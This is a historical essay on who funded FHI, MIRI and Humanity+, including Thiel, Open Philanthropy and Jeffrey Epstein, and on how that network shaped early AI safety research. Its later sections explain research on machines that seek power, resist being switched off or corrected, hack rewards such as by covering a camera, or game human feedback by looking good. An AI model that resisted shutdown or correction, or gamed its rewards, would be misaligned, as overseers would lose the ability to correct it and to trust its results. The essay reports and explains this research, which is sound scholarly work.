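The Oxford Martin School says its direct funding ended in 2012, but Sandberg records another £1.2 million after that. The later sum was for one programme, so the two accounts are consistent if "direct" means general funding for the institute.

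The first £1.3 million came to about £190,000 a year and was less than 2% of James Martin's gift to the university. The school expected research that could change policy, so FHI's staff had to be able to answer the question "so what?" Amlin wanted FHI to study the risk created by insurers all relying on the same few models to estimate losses from hurricanes and earthquakes. An error in one model could hit the whole industry at once, much as shared mistakes about mortgages had hit the banks in 2007 and 2008. FHI studied the problem and helped produce a scoring system for such risks in 2015. Sandberg thought the work useful but not a natural fit, and FHI passed it on to another Oxford institute.

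Research of this kind could make FHI look unfocused. Sandberg quotes a Less Wrong commenter who blamed the lack of unrestricted money: "we have to chase academic funding pots". The commenter worried that private donors would hold the less relevant work against FHI.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, solved that problem. The grant-maker grew out of GiveWell's work with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Together, the two grants were more than three times the total in the table. At the average rate of the years before, the 2018 grant alone would have funded FHI for 36 years.

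FHI grew to about 40 staff but left a large part of the second grant unspent. The grant was the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received, but the faculty had little capacity to process new appointments, and from 2020 it froze both hiring and fundraising at the institute. One of FHI's administrators invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

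### A few large donors in California

The Singularity Institute had about $32,000 in hand at the end of 2004. Thiel began donating soon afterwards. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* quotes *The Optimist*, a book on the AI industry, which dates his first funding to 2005. *SIAI* (2011), a Less Wrong reader's study of the institute's tax filings, dates his earliest gift to 2006, based on information from the institute. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* places Thiel's first donation in Tyler Emerson's time as executive director, which covers both dates.

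Three men gave the institute $323,000 in 2007, most of its donations for the year: Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. A reader who had pledged to send someone to one of the institute's summer courses wanted to know where the money would go, and admitted that he had been wrong to assume the institute lived on small gifts from enthusiasts.

Some donors also had formal power. A commenter who knew the institute's affairs wrote that its board had changed a good deal since the theft of 2009 and now consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three major recent donors, who could therefore outvote the staff. The comment does not name the donors.

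By February 2011 the institute's income for the past year was somewhere between $500,000 and $700,000, and $250,000 of it had come from Thiel. Karnofsky also noted down what the four full-time employees earned:

$80,000 (Yudkowsky) + $60,000 (Vassar) + $50,000 (Willey) + $36,000 (Salamon) = $226,000.

Thiel's gift would have covered all four salaries. The institute told Karnofsky that it had no immediate plans for more money, but that a team to build a Friendly AI could one day cost several million dollars a year.

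At the same meeting, the institute told Karnofsky that Jaan Tallinn had spent several days travelling around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to its ideas, had found nobody, and had become a donor. The institute was trying to impress a charity evaluator, but the story suggests that the argument about AI won Tallinn over.

### How much depended on the largest donor

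MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated on 30 April 2026, gives lifetime totals for everyone who has given at least $5,000 and is willing to be listed. Open Philanthropy has given the most, $15,925,143. Tallinn has given $1,631,447 and the Thiel Foundation $1,627,000. Tallinn has also given through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is listed separately at $3.4 million. About 180 of MIRI's 4,813 contributors are on the list. Together they have given $39.8 million, and the five largest contributors account for 70% of that.

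Yudkowsky (2016) expected MIRI to spend $1.6 million in 2016 and hoped for $2.2 million in 2017. He gave these figures in *What MIRI does, and why*, an email to the financier Jeffrey Epstein that the US Justice Department later released. Together with the tax filings and Karnofsky's notes, the figures allow a rough comparison.

| Period | Largest named donor | Gift | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
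| 2007 | Thiel | $125,000 | $323,000 from the three largest donors | at most 39% |
| Year to February 2011 | Thiel | $250,000 | income of $500,000 to $700,000 | 36–50% |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 | spending of $1.6 million | 31% |
| All years to April 2026 | Open Philanthropy | $15.9 million | $39.8 million from named donors | 40% |

The rows measure slightly different things, but in each row one donor accounts for about a third of the money or more. MIRI replaced Thiel with a much richer supporter and remained about as dependent on its largest donor as before.

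The last figure is too high, however, because it leaves out anonymous gifts. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* has a separate list of donors who have given at least $500,000, without the sums. Three of them are unnamed investors in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The nine donors named on this list stand in exact order of size, so the positions of the unnamed ones show roughly how much they gave. One of them, who gave in 2018 and 2021, stands above Open Philanthropy and has therefore probably given more than $15.9 million. Another stands just above Tallinn and the third just below Thiel. Adding the least that each can have given makes the total at least

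$39.8m + $15.9m + $1.6m + $1.1m = $58.4 million,

and brings Open Philanthropy's share down to 27% at most.

Cryptocurrency fortunes are MIRI's largest source of money. Ethereum's inventor, Vitalik Buterin, has given $5.4 million, and Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar currencies, has given $773,000. Together with the unnamed investors and two smaller donors, they have given at least $25 million. Some of this came after the 2010s, including everything from the investor who gave in 2026.

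Small donors mattered more to MIRI in the years between Thiel's donations and those of the Ethereum investors. In the autumn of 2016 it was trying to raise $750,000 from the public, and had raised $257,000 with twelve days left. Yudkowsky feared that supporters had heard about the $500,000 from Open Philanthropy and concluded that MIRI needed less from them. If he was right, a large grant adds less to a charity's budget than its size suggests, and makes the charity more dependent on the funder.

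According to Open Philanthropy, Nick Beckstead, Daniel Dewey and Karnofsky were chiefly responsible for the reasoning behind that grant. They saw a strong chance of renewing it the next year. Karnofsky had advised donors in 2012 to hold their money back. Dewey had held posts at the Singularity Institute and FHI, and Beckstead had written a report on dangerous technologies with Bostrom and others at FHI. So by 2016 the network's main funder employed people from the network, which Thiel, as far as is known, had never done.

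### Why Thiel stopped

MIRI lists the Thiel Foundation as a past contributor, its label for donors who have given less than $500 in the last five years. Peter Thiel's support had therefore effectively ended by the spring of 2021, and probably well before that. *Thiel on AI and Racing with China*, a 2024 post on Less Wrong, mentions that he spoke at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013 and had not been active in these circles for about a decade.

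Thiel gave his own explanation in a talk at the Oxford Union, which New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes. He recalled that in about 2003 people thought superhuman AI was dangerous but were generally hopeful about it, and that the Singularity Institute wanted faster progress with only "a little bit" of care. When he got back in touch with people there by 2015, they no longer seemed in a hurry. He said the project had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp" and had gone "from transhumanism to Luddite". He felt that an April 2022 post by Yudkowsky, which declared that humanity would not solve the problem of controlling AI, had confirmed his suspicion.

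He explained why he lost sympathy but did not mention his donations, so his account does not show when or why he stopped donating. The blogger who connected this to his funding called the connection "speculative and somewhat polemical".

Thiel's memory of the institute is also doubtful. Yudkowsky had begun to worry about badly chosen goals by 2001, several years before Thiel's first gift, so Thiel was funding work on the dangers of AI from the start. By 2015 MIRI had sold the Summit and spent much of its effort on mathematics workshops, so the comparison with Burning Man fits poorly. He may have been thinking of the social scene around the institute. But he was right that the mood had changed, and that people who had once wanted to be the first to build a superintelligence were now more inclined to want everyone to go slowly.

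Another possible reason is that he had found other ways to put money into AI. The Less Wrong post describes him as a founding investor in OpenAI and a major investor in DeepMind. In 2006 hardly any company was trying to build general AI, so someone who wanted it built had few places to send money apart from a small charity. A decade later he could buy shares in companies that were trying to build it.

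### Did his money give libertarians control?

James Hughes wrote in 2012 that Thiel's donations had helped libertarians and singularitarians to dominate the transhumanist movement. Thiel funded several of the movement's causes at the same time, including the Singularity Institute, anti-ageing research, the Seasteading Institute and Leverage Research, a Californian group that studied psychology and social change.

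Some of this money reached people who sat on the Humanity+ board. Patri Friedman, who directed the Seasteading Institute, had a seat in 2009. Vassar was president of the Singularity Institute when he joined the board, and Goertzel was still on the institute's staff when he became chair of Humanity+. Hughes was right if he meant that organisations Thiel backed supplied some of the association's new leaders.

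The claim of control goes much further, and several facts count against it. Members elected the board, and Hughes's own surveys had found that most members leaned left. Friedman, the most obvious libertarian of the three, left after a year. The other two did not form a bloc, as Goertzel's public attack on the Singularity Institute in 2010 showed. Humanity+ itself is not among the recipients in these accounts of Thiel's giving.

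Thiel did not control even the Singularity Institute, the organisation that depended on him most. He supplied more than a third of its income in at least one year, and by his own account it then became something he disliked. A donor who gives that much can make an organisation larger or smaller. The Institute used its budget to run a visiting fellowship and a growing annual conference, which made its part of the movement more visible than Hughes's. That visibility is probably what Hughes had noticed, and it would have been galling to someone who believed most transhumanists agreed with him.

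### Jeffrey Epstein's gifts

Epstein was a wealthy American who cultivated well-known scientists and gave some of them money. In 2008 he pleaded guilty in Florida to procuring a child for prostitution and to soliciting a prostitute. In July 2019 the authorities arrested him on federal sex-trafficking charges, and he died in jail. The Tech's *Epstein’s ties with MIT further revealed in latest DOJ document release* (2026) reports that the Justice Department published about three million pages on the case on 30 January 2026. The files include years of ordinary correspondence, so the appearance of a person's name in them is not evidence of wrongdoing.

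Goertzel responded with an essay and a video, which Fancy Comma's *Science in the Epstein files* (2026) dates to 20 February. In the essay, *Goertzel vs Epstein*, he put the total he had received for his work at about $360,000 over some seventeen years. He reconstructed most of the details from the released emails.

| Year | What the money was for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | A year's research fellowship at the University of New Mexico | $100,000 |
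| 2009 | A videographer, a conference and six months' work on a book | about $62,000 |
| 2011 | His AI work, through Humanity+ | $10,000 |
| 2013 | $30,000 through Humanity+ and $20,000 towards a Hong Kong research grant | $50,000 |
| 2014 | $45,000 towards another Hong Kong grant and $25,000 for an AI laboratory in Ethiopia | $70,000 |
| 2015 | $35,000 towards a Hong Kong grant and $30,000 for analysing data on longevity | $65,000 |
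| 2016 | Drinks and snacks at a conference | $3,000 |

The amounts do add up to $360,000. Goertzel also wrote that about $100,000 of the total came after Epstein's sentence in 2008 and the rest before, but in his own list, $100,000 came before the sentence and $260,000 after.

Newspapers had reported some of the gifts earlier. The New York Times, as quoted by LittleSis, reported that an Epstein charity gave $20,000 to the World Transhumanist Association in 2011 and that his foundation gave $100,000 towards Goertzel's salary. LittleSis combines the two into a single $120,000 gift in 2011. The $100,000 is almost certainly the 2001 fellowship, since the Times took it from Goertzel's résumé and his list has no other payment of that size. The $20,000 may include the $10,000 that Goertzel dates to 2011.

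Humanity+ has acknowledged that it received a third sum of $100,000 in 2018 from a foundation called Gratitude America, for research and education on AI. This gift is not on Goertzel's list. Epstein's gifts to or through the association totaled $150,000 if the $20,000 reported for 2011 includes Goertzel's $10,000, and $160,000 if it does not.

Humanity+ stated that the foundation had not put Epstein's name on the donation, and that the association knew nothing of his alleged crimes when it accepted the money. It condemned the alleged crimes and said that he had never been a member and that his ideas about eugenics conflicted with its philosophy. The statement covers only the 2018 gift. Epstein had been convicted ten years earlier, and Goertzel, whom the Times described as the association's vice chairman, had known him since 2001. These facts don't show that Goertzel or anyone else on the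 board knew who was behind Gratitude America.

Goertzel says that he knew nothing of Epstein's crimes, met him only in offices and never visited his island or flew on his jet. Epstein told Goertzel that he had gone to jail for soliciting a prostitute and that political enemies had framed him. Goertzel believed this without looking into it. He calls that a real mistake and says he deeply regrets the whole relationship.

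Goertzel gave a longer defence in an interview for *After Epstein* (2026), published in The Beachcomber, a local paper on the island where he lives. He said that the case had attracted little attention in 2008. The Beachcomber found that the New York Times, CBS News and the Guardian, among others, had covered it that year, and that one article had described a police account involving a fourteen-year-old girl. Goertzel did not remember reading any of this. He was going through a divorce at the time, and his business was failing.

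He also called the money "pretty trivial" beside the roughly $50 million that his AI projects may have raised from all sources. It was less than 1% of that total, but the percentage is a little misleading because some of the gifts brought in public money. Goertzel recalled that for one grant, the Hong Kong government added nine times whatever a private donor put in. If that ratio applied to all three Hong Kong gifts on his list, Epstein's $100,000 secured another $900,000. And the 2001 fellowship came when Goertzel was struggling to pay the rent and, he said, saved him from having to get an ordinary job.

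Goertzel wrote that Epstein never tried to control the research. He remembered two of Epstein's suggestions: an IQ test for machines, which nobody funded, and a theory that deception is the core of all intelligence, which Goertzel thought far-fetched.

The documents show a weaker connection with the Singularity Institute and MIRI. Goertzel's list includes $2,000 to the institute in 2009 for a videographer. In October 2016 Yudkowsky wrote to Epstein about MIRI's research. When Epstein asked about the fundraiser, Yudkowsky told him when it had begun and why it might be going slowly. He had first shown colleagues the text, describing the recipient as "a hedgefundish person who asked for more reading". The emails record no gift, and MIRI says it decided not to take Epstein's money.

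### What a common donor proves

Critics have treated the money as evidence of a common purpose. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, argued that effective altruism is "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". In her view, the same people have pursued the same agenda since the 1990s, but they now describe it in terms of safety and receive money from technology billionaires who have a financial interest in AI, biotechnology and cryptocurrency.

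Much of her case rests on what the founders wrote, and that part has to be judged by the texts. The donations are weaker support. A gift is evidence of what the donor wanted, or at least was willing to be seen funding, but it is poor evidence of what the recipient wanted, because organisations short of money take what they can get. FHI studied insurance models for Amlin without becoming interested in insurance for its own sake. Goertzel estimated that he had approached hundreds of possible funders, and he thought about most of them as little as he could.

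Sharing a donor is even weaker evidence that two recipients agree. Thiel funded both MIRI and seasteading, but people can work on safe AI without supporting libertarian cities. Brian Tomasik gave MIRI $26,010 although he thought space colonisation would probably increase suffering. Martine Rothblatt, an entrepreneur who hopes people will live on as software, gave $25,000. They are unlikely to have agreed on what a good future would look like, but both had reasons to care how advanced AI turned out.

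The donors' financial interests don't consistently predict what they funded. Thiel and Moskovitz both made fortunes from Facebook, Thiel as its first outside investor. But Thiel turned away from MIRI as it became more cautious about AI, while Moskovitz's foundation began funding it.

Funding is better evidence of influence or shared aims when the donor's role and terms are also known. Donors on the Singularity Institute's board could vote on what it did. The Martin School's wish for policy research and the terms of the European grant changed how FHI's staff spent their time. Open Philanthropy let FHI choose its own subjects, which suggests more agreement about aims than any of the earlier grants do. A funder rarely gives £13.3 million without conditions to people whose judgement it doubts.

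## From forum to research field: the network's part in early AI safety, 2010–2020

Peter Thiel expected no financial return from his donations to the Singularity Institute, but its conference led him to one of his best investments. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a British neuroscientist and former video game designer, spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. His opening slide showed the name DeepMind, which he had never used in public before. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation and most wanted a minute with Thiel.

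DeepMind became a leading AI laboratory and one of the first to employ people to work on AI safety. The network also reached AI research through new institutes, effective altruism and published papers. The evidence is much better for some of these routes than for others.

### DeepMind's founders

Hassabis approached Thiel at a party at Thiel's house. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the bishop and the knight, which have the same nominal value but different strengths. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he said later, in a New York Times account relayed by Business Insider. Thiel met him and his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the next day.

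Hodson reports that Thiel contributed £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised. The Times puts his investment at about $2.25 million, nearly the same sum at the exchange rate of the time. Although Hodson relied mostly on anonymous sources, this link is well documented, because the two accounts agree on the money and Hassabis confirmed the long preparation.

This link was financial, however, and shows little about safety. At the 2009 Summit, Thiel said his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive. He wanted new technology to prevent economic decline, and DeepMind promised to build such technology.

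Jaan Tallinn played a smaller part in funding DeepMind than people often assume. In a comment correcting *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that his fund had missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014, so that stake was worth roughly $6 million.

Legg had older ties to the network than Hassabis did. Around 2000 he worked for Webmind, an AI company that Ben Goertzel ran in New York. On Halloween 2009 he gave a talk called "Machine Super Intelligence" to about 50 people at a meeting of the British Humanity+ group in London. Its last slide was a forecast for the early 2020s that he called the "Halloween Scenario" (Wood, 2009, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*). He also spoke about measuring intelligence at the 2010 Summit (MIRI, *Singularity Summit*). In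 an interview published on Less Wrong in 2011, he named AI as his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered disease.

The Singularity Institute may well have given Legg a prize, but the talks are much better evidence. A 2026 copy of Wikipedia's *Shane Legg* states as fact that the institute gave him $10,000 for his doctoral work. An earlier copy names the institute's Canadian branch and traces the story to the introduction of an interview on a self-published blog.

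Hassabis spoke at FHI's conference in January 2011, five months after the Summit, so his circle and Bostrom's had met by then, but the talk doesn't show that he agreed with Bostrom's draft on superintelligence. The contract that DeepMind's founders reportedly made with Google is better evidence that they took worries about superintelligence seriously. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that it gave an Ethics Board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind might build. Neither company has published the board members' names, and DeepMind declined to answer questions about the agreement.

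### Effective altruism in the same building

Toby Ord, the philosopher who devised the reversal test with Bostrom, worked at FHI while helping to start effective altruism. In 2009 he and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities.

In his early work, Ord compared health programmes in poor countries and found that some did hundreds or thousands of times as much good per pound as others. If one programme does a hundred times as much good as another, a donor who picks the weaker one loses 99% of the good the money could have done. Ord concluded that choosing an effective programme can matter more than giving more money.

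People can use the same reasoning to compare whole causes. Someone who accepts Bostrom's claim that the future could contain an enormous number of good lives, and who counts those lives equally with present ones, will rate even a small reduction in the risk of extinction very highly. This argument led people whose first cause was malaria nets to take up AI. Its weakest point is the numbers, because researchers can measure how many deaths a net prevents, but nobody can measure how far a paper on AI reduces the chance of extinction.

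The Centre for Effective Altruism, which Ord and MacAskill helped to found, had offices in Littlegate House, as did FHI. The two organisations ran a joint project on how governments should set priorities and handle new technological risks. Sandberg recalls that they influenced each other, with effective altruists taking up existential risk and FHI beginning to choose subjects by asking where its own work would make the most difference.

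Less Wrong was another way into the movement, but its importance is harder to judge because the 2016 diaspora survey shows how many of the site's readers had joined the movement, not how many of the movement's members had come from the site.

### Cambridge, Puerto Rico and OpenAI

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became its first executive director, and in Sandberg's view he did much to establish it. Rees was a former president of the Royal Society and had written about human extinction without being a transhumanist, so the centre gave the subject a second academic home with a different reputation from FHI's.

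FHI also tried to win over computer scientists, many of whom doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. In response, its staff submitted papers to AI conferences. In September 2013 the institute hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the keynote. Russell became the best-known AI researcher to argue that the field should change its aims.

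Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In January 2015 it held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, company founders and people from the network. Attendees backed an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial, with a list of research priorities by Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of FHI. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million.

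The institute's first round of grants gave about $7 million to 37 projects. About a quarter of the money went to FHI's researchers. Most of the rest went to university scientists, including many with no earlier connection to the network. The conference probably widened the field most through the grants to these newcomers. Krakovna later joined DeepMind to work on safety.

Musk had met Hassabis in 2012 at a conference organised by Thiel, who had invested in both their companies, according to The News International's *Elon Musk*. Musk hoped to settle people on Mars as a refuge, and Hassabis pointed out that a dangerous AI could follow them there.

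In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and a group of researchers founded OpenAI. Ough recalls in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Altman had already written that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. Musk had praised the book too. Their public statements are good evidence that the network's ideas helped to motivate both men. The network's money and people followed in 2017, when Open Philanthropy made a large grant to OpenAI and Holden Karnofsky joined the board.

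OpenAI's founders did not simply carry out Bostrom's advice, though. They promised to share their research widely so that no one company would control AI. In a 2017 paper, Bostrom warned that openness could narrow the gap between competing projects, leaving the leading project less time to be careful.

He had already studied such races with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can move faster by spending less effort on safety. More rivals and more hostility can raise the chance of disaster. More information can also raise it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it would have to give up to win. The model leaves out the possibility that teams could use the information to agree on a slower pace.

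In 2017 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, joined FHI to set up a programme on AI governance, which became the institute's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford to escape the university's restrictions and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. FHI also held a workshop on criminal and military uses of AI, which led to an influential report in 2018. Its authors included Miles Brundage of FHI, Shahar Avin of the Cambridge centre, and Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Joint work of this kind is stronger evidence of a connection than having the same investor or being invited to the same event.

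### Why a machine might seek power

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented "The Basic AI Drives" at the first of the AGI research conferences that Goertzel and Bruce Klein had created. The paper argues that machines with very different goals would share some intermediate ones. Yudkowsky had been making similar claims in his writing since 2001. Bostrom analyzed the idea philosophically in a 2012 article in the journal *Minds and Machines*, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* made it famous.

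Alexander Turner, a doctoral student in Oregon, proved a limited version of this claim. He presented his results on Less Wrong in December 2019. In 2021, he and four colleagues published them as "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One of the four was Andrew Critch, who had worked at MIRI.

A simple example shows how the argument works. A machine must choose between two doors. Behind the left door it is switched off. Behind the right one it can choose among three other endings. Give each of the four endings a value at random, by the same rule. Each is then equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the best one is behind the right door is

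3 ÷ 4 = 75%.

With 99 endings behind the right door, the chance is 99%. Under most goals, the best choice is the one that keeps more options open, so the machine does not have to value survival for its own sake.

Turner's proofs apply to machines that choose perfectly and to goals drawn in a balanced way from all possible goals. Trained systems often choose badly, and engineers do not pick goals at random. The first premise of Goertzel's "Scary Idea" has the same weakness, because it concerns minds picked at random. Making the old claim mathematically precise made its assumptions easier to see.

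### Machines that accept correction

A machine is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Omohundro's argument suggests that most machines with goals would resist, since they cannot reach a goal once they are off. Armstrong offered a remedy in an FHI report of 2010. Suppose that a robot expects to score 10 points if it finishes its work and 2 if somebody presses its off button. It can gain 8 points by blocking the button. Armstrong would have its designers add a bonus whenever anyone presses it:

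bonus = expected score without a press − expected score with a press = 10 − 2 = 8.

The robot now expects 10 points either way, and has no reason to interfere.

Armstrong and three MIRI researchers, including Yudkowsky, examined this approach in "Corrigibility", a paper for a workshop at a major AI conference in January 2015. They found that a robot that does not care whether anyone presses the button also has no reason to keep the button working. It might build a more capable successor without one, a problem they left unsolved.

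Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley took a different approach in "The Off-Switch Game" (2016), which cited the MIRI paper. Their robot is unsure what its user wants. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to the user and a 40% chance of costing 10. If it acts at once, it can expect

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points.

If it lets the user decide, and the user switches it off whenever the action would be harmful, it can expect

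0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points.

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, but only while it is uncertain and the user has good judgement. A robot that is sure it knows best gains nothing by waiting for the user to decide.

Armstrong also worked with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind on machines that learn by trial and error. In one of their examples, a robot gets a reward for sorting boxes indoors and a larger one for fetching boxes from outside. Whenever it rains, someone has to stop the robot and carry it in. The robot may learn that going out brings little reward and stay indoors, although its owner only wanted to keep it dry. Their paper "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) showed that some common learning methods already ignore such interruptions in the long run, and that another could be altered to do the same.

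By the end of 2017 DeepMind was testing whether an AI could be turned off, avoid unintended side effects and cope with conditions unlike those in its training (Fortune 2017). Legg, Krakovna and Orseau were among the researchers. Armstrong wrote the 2010 report and co-wrote both the 2015 workshop paper and the paper with DeepMind, so corrigibility is one of the clearest cases of an idea passing from the network into machine learning. The problem also became narrower. It is useful to build a learner whose training isn't affected by interruptions, but Yudkowsky mainly worried about a machine clever enough to plan around them.

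### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They sorted research on accidents, meaning harm that designers do not intend, into five problems and used a cleaning robot as their running example.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Earlier versions of the idea |
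|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Break a vase that stands in its way | Yudkowsky's wish-granting device |
| Reward hacking | Cover its camera, because it earns points for seeing no dirt | Debates about "wireheading", in which a mind triggers its own reward |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone, because nobody has time to check every item | Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky about plans that people cannot check |
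| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | Research on control systems and on learning by trial and error |
| Distributional shift | Clean a factory in a way that is safe only in an office | Statistics, and the story of the tanks and the cloudy days |

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", had been among the four people at MIRI's first workshop in 2012. The paper kept the network's central point that a machine can do harm without malice by following a badly chosen objective. It left out intelligence explosions, the conquest of the world, the demand for a proof of safety and everything about posthuman life. It mentioned fears about superintelligence but set them aside on the grounds that extreme scenarios made the discussion speculative and imprecise, so a student could now run an experiment on AI safety without holding any opinion about extinction.

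Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as putting Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns into practice. They link side effects to Bostrom's paperclip machine, and reward hacking to Yudkowsky's stories of deceptive machines. This account is plausible for the first three problems, though a resemblance does not prove that the problems came from Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's work. It fits poorly for the last two, safe exploration and distributional shift, which engineers had studied for decades.

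A year later Christiano, Jan Leike, Legg, Amodei and two others published a way to teach a machine a goal that nobody can write down. A person watches pairs of short clips of the machine's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns to give each clip a score, *r*, that fits the choices:

chance that the person prefers clip A = e^*r*(A) ÷ (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)).

The machine then practises to raise its score. With about 900 such choices, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. Companies later used the method to train language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. Leike had worked at FHI before he joined DeepMind, and Ough counts the method among the achievements of FHI's former staff. Others share the credit, because computer scientists had been training machines on human ratings since the 2000s.

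The method rewards whatever the person prefers to see, so a machine can also improve its score by looking good.

### An "epistemic community"

Social scientists began to study AI safety in the 2020s. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. It examines four kinds of activity: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

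The study begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows debates online. The student takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers on the forums in the evening. Each step strengthens the next, because the same forum carries the arguments, the career advice and discussion of the research. Salamon's visiting fellows of 2009 had followed a similar path on a much smaller scale. The study also cites the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose Future Fund put large sums into the community in 2022, before his exchange went bankrupt that November.

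Ahmed and colleagues make a good case that such a community exists and can renew itself. They cannot show how much of AI safety it accounts for, because they chose to study only people who share these ideas. The study appeared in a journal issue critical of the AI industry, to which Émile Torres also contributed, according to Tech Policy Press's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

### Two groups of researchers

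Roytburg and Miller measured how separate AI safety research is from AI ethics, which studies harms such as biased software. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 phrases about safety and 102 about ethics. A language model then removed irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442 by 20,690 authors. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety phrases, 2,959 matched only ethics phrases, and 609 matched both.

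The safety phrases show how far the network's vocabulary had spread. They include "corrigibility", "instrumental goals" and "tool AI", a term central to a 2012 Less Wrong post by Karnofsky.

To study collaboration, Roytburg and Miller kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked those who had written together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one group. They also give a figure for each side, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both, but the three fit together if 100 collaborations divide like this:

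- 47 between two safety authors
- 36 between two ethics authors
- 17 between one of each

The overall share is then 47 + 36 = 83%. The share is 47 ÷ (47 + 17) = 73% for safety authors and 36 ÷ (36 + 17) = 68% for ethics authors, and both match the published figures apart from rounding. The overall share is higher than either because the 17 crossings count against both groups but only once in the total.

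The 83% also covers only specialists, people whose papers all fall on one side, and so excludes the roughly half of the 4,564 authors who had a mixed record. The separation among specialists is greater than chance would produce, since only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one group if they had chosen partners at random.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that the link between the two groups depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 53%. Most of this dependence therefore comes from how scientists collaborate in general rather than from any quarrel between the groups.

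The share of author pairs connected by a short chain of co-authors is a better sign of distance. Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. The difference is clear but moderate. Co-authorship also doesn't show links between people who read and use one another's work without writing together.

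### The other roots of AI safety

The fear of powerful machines predates the network. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that people might lose control of increasingly capable machines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. Engineers had also long worked on making aircraft, power stations and software fail safely.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that most AI safety research continues this engineering tradition. On 1 November 2023 they searched two academic databases for AI papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained forms of "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected to eleven influential ones, removed those that did not fit, and read the remaining 383.

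Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as a blurred picture that a program might misread. Others dealt with deliberate attacks, systems that nobody can inspect, and machines that take dangerous actions while learning. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", contained the papers on corrigibility and on AI as a threat to human existence. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that defining the field by existential risk is misleading and may drive away people who could help.

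Their evidence is strong against the claim that all AI safety comes from transhumanism or effective altruism. It is a weaker measure of the network's influence, because they left out Less Wrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the network's research appeared, and included few papers that had not passed peer review. A search for "robust" also finds papers by statisticians who may never have thought of themselves as safety researchers.

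Some of the network's ideas also appear in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's larger groups. One group, on the lack of control over AI systems, covers machines whose goals differ from people's and systems that develop their own goals during training, an idea that researchers at MIRI and FHI helped develop in 2019. The two traditions were already mixed in the eleven papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh started from, which include *Concrete Problems* and the research priorities that Dewey wrote with Russell and Tegmark.

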